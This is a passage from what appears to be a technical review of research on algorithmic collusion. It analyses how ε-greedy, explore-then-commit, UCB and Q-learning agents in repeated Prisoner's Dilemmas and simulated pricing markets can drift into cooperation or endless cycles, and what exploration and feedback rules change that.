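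The main obstacle to such a pattern is that the players explore separately and so rarely switch in the same round. When one player returns to cooperation alone, it receives 0, which lowers its value for cooperation, while the other receives 1 for defecting, which raises its value for defection. Both changes favor joint defection, and the published simulations end there. Douglas and colleagues show runs of 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.01 for two sets of payoffs, and defection has the higher value at the end of both. An earlier version of the paper, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), mentions "bouts of periodic cooperation" along the way. Joint defection is therefore the likely outcome, but the proof does not exclude endless switching in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

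Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found recurrent switching of this kind among ε-greedy learners with a constant step size. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove for learners of that type that only the equilibrium survives in the long run when exploration is rare but persistent, though the learners can take extremely long to reach it.

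The more general result of Douglas and colleagues, for players who keep a minimum probability on each action, avoids the problem by assuming that the strategies settle. To show why the assumption matters, they construct a rule under which strategies never settle. Both players cooperate with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds. They draw separately, but their choices are correlated across rounds because their probabilities rise and fall together, as they did with the shared drift in the earlier example. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, cooperation earns an average payoff of 0.74 and defection 0.57. With β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, cooperation earns slightly less than defection, 0.62 compared with 0.64.

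Nobody would choose this artificial rule to set prices. Douglas and colleagues point out that constant ε-greedy also has a practical drawback. In an environment with fixed average payoffs, a player with ε = 0.1 and two actions keeps choosing the worse one in 5% of rounds, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A player can do better only by reducing its random exploration towards zero.

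### Exploration that ends

Explore-then-commit works like an A/B test. The player chooses actions at random for a fixed number of rounds, t*, and then plays the action with the higher average payoff in every later round.

If both players explore for a single round, they end in joint cooperation with probability 25%, whatever the payoffs. This happens when both cooperate in that round, because each then values cooperation at β and defection, which it has not tried, at 0. If the players instead valued an untried action at 0.5, they would also choose cooperation after a round of joint defection, because 0.5 is more than the 0.25 they had just received, and the probability would be 50%.

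With more exploratory rounds, the players' random choices become less likely to match by accident. Row's averages approach 0.375 for cooperation and 0.625 for defection, the values against an opponent who cooperates half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability of joint cooperation falls at least exponentially in t*, and they approximate it as exp(−Kt*), where

K = (1 − β + γ)² / (2[β² + (1 − γ)²] + (1 + β − γ)²)

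For β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, K is 1/18. The formula describes how fast the probability falls but estimates its level poorly, since it would give 95% after one round. The normal approximation from which they derive it gives a probability of about 1% after 50 exploratory rounds and 0.04% after 100. In a game with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, where a slight correlation makes cooperation look better, the probability after 100 rounds is still about 13%. The bound they prove is much weaker, and for β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25 it drops below one half only after about 800 rounds.

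These results hold only if the players keep to their commitment. After a long exploration, both commit to defection, which they value at 0.625 but which then yields only 0.25. If they kept comparing averages, their average for defection would fall below their 0.375 for cooperation, and they would go back to cooperating.

The same thing happens when exploration fades gradually. Douglas and colleagues study ε-greedy players whose exploration rate in round t is η^t, where η is slightly below 1. The players choose at random at first and eventually play their greedy action almost always. With η = 0.999, the probability of playing the other action after 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 45,000.

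Early play is nearly uncorrelated, so both players soon prefer defection. As joint defections accumulate, ξ_D approaches 1 and the value of defection falls towards γ. The condition for cooperation to look better then becomes ξ_C > γ/β.

The players now cooperate only when they explore. When one does, its opponent also cooperates about half the time early on, and almost never later. If defection stays the greedy action, row cooperates an expected 1/(2(1 − η)) times in total, and column also cooperates in an expected 1/(4(1 − η²)) of those rounds. For η = 0.999, that is about 125 out of 500. The ratio is 1/(2(1 + η)), which approaches 1/4 as η approaches 1. The value of cooperation therefore stays at about β/4, while that of defection falls to γ. As an approximate rule, the players end up cooperating if γ/β is below 1/4.

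The rule fits the simulations, in which Douglas and colleagues ran 30 pairs of players for 10,000 rounds at each combination of payoffs. Joint cooperation was common when γ was below roughly β/4 and rare when it was above. Slower decay made the boundary sharper because players explored for more rounds, which left less to chance. In the game with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, defection should usually win, but γ is only slightly above β/4, which is about 0.19. Their approximate formula gives cooperation a probability of roughly 0.1 when η = 0.99 and almost 0 when η = 0.999. The formula follows only one player and ignores what happens if that player switches to cooperation first and receives 0 for a while. The simulated boundary suggests that this has little effect on the overall pattern.

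Early competition can thus lead to cooperation later, so anyone who monitors a market by watching how the algorithms behave at the start could be misled. A longer exploration phase prevents this under explore-then-commit, but slower decay does not. In games with γ/β well below 1/4, slower decay makes cooperation more certain.

The speed of decay also matters because, at a rate of η^t, a player explores only finitely many times. If the rate fell more slowly, for example as 1/t, both players would try each action infinitely often in independently chosen rounds. Permanent joint cooperation would then be impossible, for the same reason as under Thompson sampling.

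### Identical rules without randomness

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules explore without random draws. In each round, the player calculates an index for each action and plays the action with the higher one:

index of action a = V_a + √(2 ln(1/δ) / N_a)

Here N_a is the number of times the player has played action a, and δ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for smaller δ and shrinks as the player plays the action more. An untried action has an infinite index, so the player tries every action once. Later, it returns to a neglected action whenever the index of its usual action falls below the neglected action's index.

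Two players with the same deterministic rule always end up cooperating if the rule makes them try both actions at least once. Both start without any data, so they choose the same action and receive the same payoff. They then have the same data, so they choose the same action again in the next round, and so on in every later round. Each player therefore only ever receives β for cooperating and γ for defecting, and once it has tried both, cooperation always has the higher value. In terms of synchronicity, both shares equal 1 and the condition becomes β + 1 − γ > 1, which holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

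UCB players start with a tie because both actions have infinite indices. If they break it at random, one may cooperate while the other defects. Each then tries its other action in the second round, so both have now received 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With identical records, they make the same choices from the third round on.

Both players first defect, because defection has the higher average. With δ = 0.6, they defect in rounds 3 to 5, and defection's average falls from 1 to 0.44. Cooperation's average is still 0, but its bonus has not shrunk because they have played it only once. In round 6 its index is 1.01, compared with 0.94 for defection, so both players cooperate and receive 0.75. They cooperate again in round 7, which brings cooperation's average to 0.5, above defection's. Both players choose the same action in every later round, so cooperation's average can only rise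 towards β and defection's can only fall towards γ.

This works only if the players try cooperation a second time. For that, cooperation's bonus after one play must exceed γ, the level towards which the index of defection falls, which requires δ < e^(−γ²/2). With γ = 0.25 the limit is 0.97, so nearly every δ satisfies the condition.

Douglas and colleagues assume that no exact tie occurs after the second round. With δ = 0.2, however, a tie occurs in this game after six rounds, when each player has tried each action three times and both actions have averaged 0.5. If the players then choose different actions, they swap actions in the next round, and their records are equal again. Such ties require particular payoff values, and this one only delays cooperation.

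The proof no longer applies if the players are not exact copies. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 trials of 10,000 rounds in which the two players had different values of δ, drawing these values and the payoffs at random. In 41.3% of the trials, both players valued cooperation more highly than defection at the end. Nothing in a trial is random apart from the initial ties, so each setting has one outcome. The 41.3% is therefore a share of settings, not the probability that a given pair cooperates. Neighboring settings often have opposite outcomes. On a grid of 3,240 pairs of δ with fixed payoffs, players with equal values always cooperated, while cooperation and defection were mixed across the rest of the grid without a clear pattern.

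In a further 71,000 trials, both players used the same δ but one started between 1 and 99 rounds earlier. Cooperation had the higher value for both players at the end of 37.7% of these trials. This share varied little with the length of the head start, from 38.6% for the shortest fifth of delays to 36.0% for the longest fifth. There is no opponent during the head start, so Douglas and colleagues assumed that the lone player serves the whole market and earns 2β for the high price and 2γ for the low one. These early payoffs favor cooperation, and they continue to affect the early player's values because it averages all its payoffs.

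Cooperation is thus certain when the learners are exactly symmetric, but happens in about two out of five settings when they are not. Douglas and colleagues conclude that forbidding algorithms to react to rivals' prices, as some economists have proposed, would not prevent high prices of this kind, because these players never see a rival's price. They also conclude that if one supplier sells the same program to competing firms, prices may rise even though nobody designed the program to collude.

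### What noise changes

The lockstep proof requires the players to have identical payoffs as well as identical rules. If payoffs are noisy, the players' records differ after the first round, and they soon return to neglected actions at different times. A player who tries defection while the other is cooperating then learns that defecting yields a payoff of 1.

Douglas and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with two sellers, each choosing among 100 prices between 0 and 10. Unit costs are 1 and the equilibrium price is 3. Customers always buy from one of the two sellers, so both earn more when they charge the same higher price. Each earns 1 per round when both charge 3, and 4.5 when both charge 10. They ran 100 trials of each rule, each lasting 100,000 rounds. Without noise, UCB sellers learned to charge the maximum price. With noise added to demand, UCB sellers' prices were more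 scattered and generally lower than those of explore-then-commit sellers. Sellers with a constant ε stayed near the equilibrium price, and those with a decaying ε generally ended above it.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had already varied the noise systematically in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They simulated two sellers with zero costs, each of whom sold 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′ units when it charged p and its rival charged p′. The equilibrium price in this market is 0.4, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 0.8. Each seller chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 and observed only its own noisy profit. Both used UCB-tuned, a version of UCB in which the bonus also depends on how much an action's payoffs have varied.

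The noise in profits was uniformly distributed between −1/s and 1/s, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Hansen and colleagues varied s from 1/10 to 10 and simulated 500 pairs of sellers for 2 million rounds at each value. They took the last 1,000 rounds as the long-run outcome. For comparison, they ran pairs of ε-greedy sellers with ε = 0.01.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price, UCB-tuned | Pairs with prices less than one cent apart | Median price, ε-greedy |
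|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 4% | 0.41 |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

UCB sellers ended close to the equilibrium price when price experiments were uninformative, and close to the joint-profit maximum when they were informative. In the informative case, the two sellers' prices usually matched, but these high prices were not good replies to each other. At a ratio of 10, a seller earned only 81% of what the best price against its rival's actual prices would have earned.

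The ε-greedy sellers stayed near the equilibrium at every noise level, which supports the view that correlated experiments cause the high prices. Another comparison also supports this view. One seller used UCB-tuned and the other copied its price in real time, which made their experiments perfectly correlated, and they charged about as much as a monopolist using the same rule.

Each seller earns 0.144 per round if both charge the equilibrium price and 0.192 if both charge 0.8. At a ratio of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58, twelve times the difference between these profits, yet the median price was already 0.64. Sellers could therefore reach high prices without seeing their profits clearly in any single round.

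The design may have helped to preserve the high prices, because each seller permanently dropped any price whose upper confidence bound fell below another price's lower confidence bound. If both sellers dropped the low prices during a phase of matched experiments, neither could later discover that undercutting had become profitable.

Hansen and colleagues prove that when two UCB sellers choose without noise between two prices that form a Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of rounds with the low price falls to zero. The sellers' UCB index has the bonus √(2 ln t / N_a), which grows slowly with the round number t while an action goes unplayed. Each seller therefore keeps returning to the low price, and the number of these trials grows in proportion to the logarithm of t. From the third round on, both sellers always try the low price in the same rounds, so neither learns from these trials what it would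 gain by undercutting the other. Thompson samplers do discover this gain because they choose their trials separately.

In the online appendix to that study, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain the effect of correlation using a simpler seller, which fits a straight line to its past prices and sales and ignores the rival. If the two sellers' past prices were uncorrelated, the seller correctly estimates that raising its price by one unit reduces its sales by 0.9 units. It then chooses the best price given the rival's average, and two such sellers settle at 0.4. If past prices moved together perfectly, the rival raised its price whenever the seller did, so the seller estimates a loss of only 0.3 units and the best price appears to be 0.8. Hansen and colleagues call this intuition "almost correct" because it takes the correlation as given, whereas in their simulations the learning process creates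 it.

The appendix also contains runs in which the noise changes over time. If it shrinks with the square root of the round number, prices rise at moderate noise levels. At an initial ratio of 1/2.5, for example, the median price is 0.74 instead of 0.48. If the noise grows with the logarithm of the round number, the median stays at or below 0.53 even at an initial ratio of 10. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the initial experimentation, when the sellers have little data, is what matters. The runs support this only if "initial" covers a long period. In both variations, the noise in the first rounds is close to its level in the main simulations, yet the outcomes differ widely. By round 1,000, when a seller has tried each of its 91 prices about 11 times on average, the shrinking noise is down to a thirtieth of its starting level and the growing noise has increased about tenfold. Neither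 study establishes how much noise it takes to break up the coordination.

Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Amazon prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected in 2014 and 2015. They compared the top two sellers of 830 popular products and used the variability of new customer reviews as a proxy for noise in demand. For products whose reviews arrived most steadily, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because Hansen and colleagues did not know which sellers used learning algorithms and could not observe costs, which can also make prices move together. Chen, Mislove and Wilson had identified some sellers as likely users of algorithms that track competitors' prices. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs with no such seller and 0.14 for pairs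 with two. Price-tracking software therefore does not explain the high correlations, but the data are not enough to tell whether independent price experiments do.

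## Q-learning with a constant step size: convergence in some games, endless cycles in others

The existing proof does not settle whether ε-greedy players who average all their payoffs might switch between cooperation and defection forever. If they use a constant step size instead, endless switching is a normal outcome in several kinds of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The standard learner of this type uses Q-learning, a method for problems in which an action can change the situation the learner faces next. In a repeated matrix game the situation never changes, so the learner keeps one value Q per action and updates the value of the action it has just played:

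new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + γ × highest Q − old Q)

Here α is the constant step size and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next round. The γ term is the same for both actions, so it raises both values without favoring either. With γ = 0, the rule gives the constant-step value described earlier. The examples below use γ = 0 unless otherwise noted.

### From random updates to smooth flows

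Wunder and colleagues study what happens as α shrinks towards zero. If one unit of time stands for 1/α rounds, each unit then contains a huge number of tiny updates. Their randomness averages out, and the values follow smooth curves. While row's greedy action is action 1, its values change at the rates

dQ_1/dt = (1 − ε/2) × (M_1 − Q_1)

dQ_2/dt = (ε/2) × (M_2 − Q_2)

where M_i is the average payoff of action i against column's current mixture of greedy and exploratory play. Each value moves towards its target M_i at a speed proportional to how often row plays the action. If row's greedy action changes, the two speeds swap. If column's greedy action changes, the targets change. There are thus four systems of linear equations, or flows, one for each pair of greedy actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they move row's values as follows:

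| Greedy actions (row, column) | Target for cooperation | Speed | Target for defection | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2.85 | 0.95 | 3.85 | 0.05 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2.85 | 0.05 | 3.85 | 0.95 |
| Defect, defect | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The target for defection is always 1 higher than the target for cooperation. But the greedy action's value moves 19 times as fast, relative to its distance from its target, so defection's value can be below cooperation's for long periods.

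Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009) had already weighted the updates in this way in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, and compared the resulting curves with the median of 5,000 simulated runs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, one player started out preferring cooperation and the other defection. The defector's estimate of the value of defecting rose towards 4.2 until the cooperator switched to defection shortly after round 20. The estimate then fell to 1.8, the average payoff from defecting against another defector who explores this often, and both players kept defecting.

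The equations need an extra rule for ties. Suppose column defects greedily and both of row's values are 2.2. The value of whichever action row prefers falls quickly and drops below the other, so row's preference alternates. In the limit, it alternates infinitely often. The two values then fall together, which requires row to play each action in proportion to how far the other action's value is from its target. Cooperation's value is 2.05 above its target and defection's is 1.05 above, so row defects in 2.05/3.10 = 66% of rounds. If both values are rising, the greedy action's value usually rises faster, which breaks the tie.

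When both players have tied values at once, the four flows no longer determine a unique path. Wunder and colleagues deal with this by keeping the updates separate and very small, and they warn that such details can affect where play ends up.

### Six classes of two-by-two games

Wunder and colleagues sort all two-by-two games without tied payoffs into three classes according to their equilibria. The signs of two products determine the class:

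(A_11 − A_21)(A_12 − A_22) for row

(B_11 − B_12)(B_21 − B_22) for column

A player whose product is positive has a dominant action. If either product is positive, the game is in class 3 and has a single, pure equilibrium. If both are negative, each player's best reply depends on the other's action. The game is then in class 2, with two pure equilibria and a mixed one, if A_11 − A_21 and B_11 − B_12 have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the game is in class 1 and has only a mixed equilibrium.

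Each class then splits in two. A game belongs to the "b" half if some outcome that is not an equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. In class 2, where games have several equilibria, the comparison is with the lowest equilibrium payoffs.

| Class | Equilibria | Outcome both prefer | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | One mixed | No | Matching Pennies | Play converges to the mixed equilibrium |
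| 1b | One mixed | Yes | Spoiled Child | Play never converges |
| 2a | Two pure, one mixed | No | Bach or Stravinsky | Play converges to a pure equilibrium |
| 2b | Two pure, one mixed | Yes | Chicken | Play converges from some starting values and cycles from others |
| 3a | One pure | No | Deadlock | Play converges to the equilibrium |
| 3b | One pure | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Play converges from some starting values and cycles from others |

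Spoiled Child shows why such an outcome matters. The parent chooses whether to spoil or punish and the child whether to behave or misbehave. The parent's payoff comes first:

| | Child behaves | Child misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parent spoils | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Parent punishes | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

At the mixed equilibrium, the parent earns 0.67 and the child 1.5. As the players' values fall towards these levels, the parent eventually prefers to spoil and the child to behave. This gives the parent 1 and the child 2, so the values of both greedy actions rise away from the equilibrium. The child then discovers through exploration that misbehaving earns 3, the parent responds by punishing, and the cycle starts again. Wunder and colleagues report that both players do better than at the equilibrium, although the averages they give for this game, about 2 and 1.2, are impossible with these payoffs.

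In Matching Pennies the greedy actions also cycle, but no pair of actions pulls both players' values above the equilibrium level. Exploration brings the values of the greedy and the other action slightly closer together on each cycle, so the cycles shrink, though this can take a long time. Gomes and Kowalczyk simulated another game of class 1a for 400 rounds with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The median values over 5,000 runs seemed to settle, but the single run they show kept cycling, as their equations predicted. The median hid the movement because the runs were at different points of the cycle at any given time. Averages over many runs can therefore be misleading evidence of convergence. The result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns vanishing steps and unlimited time.

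In class 2a, if the players' greedy actions are not an equilibrium, they become one as soon as one player switches. In Chicken, which is in class 2b, each player gets 15 if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 20. When the players cycled in this game, they averaged at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium.

The convergence result for class 3a covers more games than the argument from obvious dominance did for Thompson sampling. If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, about 6% of games with a single pure equilibrium have an outcome that both players prefer to that equilibrium. The other 94% are in class 3a, where constant-step players converge. The argument for Thompson sampling covered 74% of these games.

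However, support for the six results is uneven. Wunder and colleagues sketch each proof in a paragraph or two, and generally assume that players start with values as high as the payoffs allow, so that they try every action greedily before settling down.

### The cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Wunder and colleagues divide the Prisoner's Dilemma cycle into four phases and name them after stages of a human conflict. The thresholds below come from their formulas, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and ε = 0.1.

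1. **Peaceful cooperation.** Both players cooperate greedily, and the value of cooperation stays near 2.85. Each occasionally defects while exploring and usually receives 4, so the value of defection slowly climbs. The phase ends when it overtakes the value of cooperation for one player, say row.
2. **Aggressive war.** Row now defects greedily. Column's value for cooperation collapses until it meets its value for defection, and the two slide down together. As column defects more often, row's gains from defecting shrink, and row's values become tied as well.
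3. **Domination.** Both players' values are tied. Play alternates between joint cooperation and rounds in which row exploits column, so column's values keep falling.
4. **Rebellion.** Once column's values are low enough, defection holds its lead over cooperation whatever row does. If row cooperates in a share p of rounds, this happens when column's tied values fall below about 1.06 + 3p, which is a little over 2 if row cooperates a third of the time. Column then defects greedily and row's values fall.

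As row's values fall, row cooperates less, so column earns less from defecting. Column's value for defection usually soon drops below its value for cooperation. Both players then prefer cooperation, the payoffs of 3 raise the value of cooperation again, and the first phase restarts.

The cycle ends only if the values fall far enough during joint defection. When defection is the greedy action for both players, its value falls towards 1.15 at a high rate, while the value of cooperation falls towards 0.15 at a low rate. If the two values are tied above 1.21, the value of defection falls faster, and the players return to cooperation. If they are tied below 1.21, the value of defection is so close to 1.15 that it falls more slowly than that of cooperation, and joint defection becomes permanent. Players who start with low values can therefore go straight to the equilibrium.

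In the run that Wunder and colleagues report, with γ = 0, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.0001, the players never reached the equilibrium in 100 units of time, equivalent to a million rounds. One player averaged about 2.75 per round and the other about 2.45, compared with 1 at the equilibrium. The cycle never repeated exactly, and it stayed irregular at all the step sizes the researchers tried.

Less exploration makes the players cooperate more. If the value of defection starts the phase of joint cooperation at 2.1, it takes about 11 units of time to overtake the value of cooperation when the exploration rate ε is 0.1, and about 24 when ε is 0.05. The time spent in joint cooperation grows in proportion to 1/ε, and Wunder and colleagues conclude that play approaches constant cooperation as ε approaches zero.

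Xu and Zhao's result seems to contradict this, since it implies that only joint defection survives in the long run when exploration is rare. The results differ because of the order in which the limits are taken. If α shrinks to zero first, the randomness disappears and the players cannot leave the cycle. If α is fixed, an unlucky series of exploratory moves can push the values below the level at which defection becomes permanent or nearly permanent, though such a series may be too improbable to ever appear in a simulation.

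### How much exploration ends the cycle

According to Banchio and Mantegazza, players return to cooperation because their values for rarely played actions are out of date. Suppose α = 0.05 and both players have just switched to defection, with their values for both actions near 2.85. Three rounds of joint defection lower the value of defection by 0.26. With ε = 0.1, a player has only a 14% chance of trying cooperation in those three rounds, so its value for cooperation usually still reflects rounds when the other player was cooperating. Both players therefore go back to cooperation before learning how badly it does against a defector.

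They call this link between the players' estimates "spontaneous coupling". The players explore independently, but their estimates contain the same error, which leads them to change their greedy actions at almost the same time. UCB players instead coordinate by trying neglected actions in the same rounds.

To find out how much exploration breaks the link, Banchio and Mantegazza use a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas in which two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Investing is cooperation. If both players start with the same values, the smooth model always settles on joint defection when the exploration rate is at least

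1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Below this critical rate, the result depends on the starting values. The players either settle on defection or reach a point where cooperation and defection have equal values, and the players keep switching between the two.

A player in this game always gains 2 − g by keeping its money, and the other player's choice always changes the first player's payoff by g. By the formula, the critical rate is one minus the square root of the ratio of the first amount to the second, so it is high when the other player's choice matters much more than the player's own. If the two amounts were equal, joint defection would pay as much as joint cooperation and the critical rate would be zero.

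With payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player's own choice changes its payoff by 1 and the other's choice changes it by 3, so the critical rate is 0.42. Solving the equations for lower rates gives the share of time in which both players prefer cooperation at the tie:

| Exploration rate ε | Share of time preferring cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.42 | 50% |

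Just above 0.42 the tie disappears and only joint defection remains. For g = 1.8 the critical rate is 0.67. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε to 0.1 or less, far below these levels. Gomes and Kowalczyk found convergence to defection in a run with a rate of 0.4, which is consistent with the critical rate of about 0.35 in their game.

The proof requires the players to start with identical values. This is a serious restriction because players who start out identical in the smooth model remain identical, so neither ever exploits the other as row does in the four-phase cycle. When Banchio and Mantegazza drop this assumption, they find chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. In one numerical example, the distance between two almost identical paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude. The tie is then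 no longer a resting point, but play stays close to it. In their example, both players' values for the two actions were nearly equal over 90% of the time, and in simulations the players preferred cooperation about as often as the symmetric model predicts.

A condition stated by Wunder and colleagues also suggests that the critical rate matters without symmetry. It guarantees convergence to defection without assuming equal starting values. The condition is that the level above which a player with tied values cannot cooperate for long, 2.79 in the example above, is no higher than the level below which a player can start a rebellion, about 1.06 + 3p. The rebellion level depends on how often the other player cooperates, but it is never below 1.21, the level at which joint defection becomes permanent. As ε increases, the levels that start at 1.21 and 2.79 approach each other, and in the investment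 game they meet exactly at the critical rate of Banchio and Mantegazza. The condition therefore holds from that rate upwards, whatever the starting values. It may also hold at somewhat lower rates, so it does not define the same threshold, and it rests on a proof sketch.

Banchio and Mantegazza criticize the earlier approximations of Gomes and Kowalczyk and of Wunder and colleagues as mutually inconsistent and dependent on heuristic choices. They also object that Wunder and colleagues recognized the problem of ties but then fell back on simulations. The criticism is fair for ties, but elsewhere all three papers use the same equations when γ = 0.

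Banchio and Mantegazza justify the equations by proving that, as the updates become smaller and more frequent, the random process stays as close as desired to the smooth curve with probability approaching 1. Their theorem covers any fixed stretch of time during which no player's greedy action changes, but not the unlimited future, so it cannot rule out the rare escapes to defection that are possible with a fixed step.

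### Equal learning rates

The cycles depend on the greedy action's value moving faster than the other's. Banchio and Mantegazza define an action's relative learning rate as the speed at which its value adjusts, divided by the sum of the speeds for all actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the relative rate is 0.95 for the greedy action and 0.05 for the other. They prove that if the relative rates are equal, a learner comes to prefer its dominant action whatever learning rules its opponents use.

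The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose both of row's values adjust at the same speed s. The target for defection is always 1 higher than that for cooperation, so the lead of defection, L, changes at the rate

dL/dt = s × (1 − L)

The equation does not depend on column's behavior, so defection's lead approaches 1 even if column keeps switching. Once defection is ahead, it stays ahead. If the two values update at different speeds, column's behavior does not cancel out, because one value reflects more recent play than the other.

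Banchio and Mantegazza suggest achieving equal rates by telling the learner what it would have earned from the other action, so that it can update both values in every round. In their example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, and all customers buy from the cheaper one. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 1.25. If the sellers start with equal values, always play greedily and update only the value of the price they charged, they may end up at either price. If they update both values, they always end up at the low price.

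A learner with bandit feedback lacks this information, but it could divide its step by the probability of the action it chose. With ε = 0.1 and a base step of 0.01, it would use a step of about 0.0105 after a greedy choice and 0.2 after an exploratory one. Both values would then move at the same average speed, and the theorem would apply in the small-step limit. The updates would be noisier, however, since a single exploratory round could shift a value considerably.

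The theorem also extends to some games without dominant actions. If all players use equal rates and explore little, they learn actions that survive the repeated removal of dominated actions. When only one pair survives, as in every two-by-two game of class 3, they learn that pair.

Unequal rates can also sustain arrangements other than joint cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza simulate two advertisers who repeatedly choose which of three search keywords to bid on. The keywords are the two advertisers' brands and a neutral term. Bidding on all three is a dominant strategy. Each advertiser earns an average of 0.3 per round if both do so, but 0.6 if neither bids on the other's brand. In more than half of 50 runs both learned to bid on everything, but in 18 they divided the market. Like cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this division broke down from time to time. One advertiser discovered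 that it could gain by bidding on the other's brand, both bid on everything for a while, and then both returned to the division.

An auctioneer could prevent this by telling each bidder enough to work out what its other options would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such feedback always exists when truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. The least revealing form is a menu of the outcomes the bidder could have had, given the others' bids. In its display-advertising auctions, Google already reports the minimum bid that would have won.

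### Do empirical means equalize the learning rates?

ε-greedy players who use empirical means ended in joint defection in the simulations of Douglas and colleagues, while those with a constant step keep cycling. A possible explanation is that a step of 1/N evens out the learning rates. A rarely played action has a small N, so it moves further each time the player tries it.

Suppose a player has preferred cooperation for 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, so it has cooperated about 9,500 times and defected about 500 times. The average learning rate for an action's value is the probability of playing that action times the step size, which is 0.95/9,500 for cooperation and 0.05/500 for defection. Both rates equal 1/10,000.

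But if the player then switches to defection, the value of defection moves at a speed of 0.95/500 and that of cooperation at 0.05/9,500, which makes defection 361 times as fast. With a constant step, the ratio would be 19. With a step of 1/N, the ratio falls to 19 only after 10,000 rounds of preferring defection, and it is still about 3 after 90,000. A step of 1/N therefore equalizes the rates only when play has been stable for a long time, and it makes the imbalance worse just after a switch, when stale values are harmful.

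In general, an action's speed after t rounds is its current probability divided by the product of t and its past share of play. The speeds are equal only if the player's current probabilities match its past shares. Equal speeds are thus a consequence of settled play, so using them to prove that play settles would be circular.

Averaging does not remove the cooperative tie either. At a resting point, each action's value equals its long-run average payoff, whatever the step size, so the 97% at ε = 0.1 also applies to players who use empirical means and always switch together.

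The general result of Douglas and colleagues assumes that both players' strategies settle. This has not been proved, but it is plausible because joint defection becomes steadily harder to leave. Near the equilibrium, defection's average payoff is 1 higher than cooperation's, and the random fluctuations in both averages shrink as the players collect more data. With a constant step size, the fluctuations never shrink, so a chance event can always restart the cycle.

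The same slowdown also makes it harder for the players to reach defection in the first place. If they are still switching after a million rounds, their averages hardly move and would take a very long time to fall to the level at which defection is safe. Any remaining cycles would get longer in proportion to the time already elapsed, so a simulation of 10,000 rounds, like those of Douglas and colleagues, could end in the middle of one. With their ε of 0.01, a player that preferred defection throughout would have tried cooperation only about 50 times in those 10,000 rounds.

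The theorem on equal learning rates therefore does not settle what happens with empirical means. A proof of convergence to joint defection would have to show that two players who explore separately cannot keep returning to cooperation together as their averages change more slowly.

### Learners that remember the last round

The players so far have no memory of past rounds, so they cannot react to each other. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies Q-learners that remember both players' last actions and keep separate values for each of the four possible previous rounds. Exploration and step size are constant, so the learners never stop changing strategies, and the paper measures the share of time they spend cooperating. Cooperation can now be an equilibrium, through a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both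 players chose the same action in the last round and defects otherwise. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the step is small enough, the learners return infinitely often to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair converges to a value that does not depend on the start. To predict whether cooperation dominates, they compare the smallest error in the values that would upset win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest that would upset permanent defection. They tested this rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The rule scored about 0.95 out of 1 at predicting whether joint defection would fill more than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for joint cooperation, because the players often spent time in rounds where only one of them cooperated.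 With ε = 0.1 and payoffs of 3.2 for joint cooperation, 0.4 for joint defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player, the rule predicts that cooperation dominates if the weight on the next round exceeds 0.54. With the familiar payoffs of 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, and the same 4 and 0, it predicts that defection dominates however much the players value the future, although learners without memory can spend most of their time cooperating in that game.

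## Softmax learners: convergence to a blurred equilibrium

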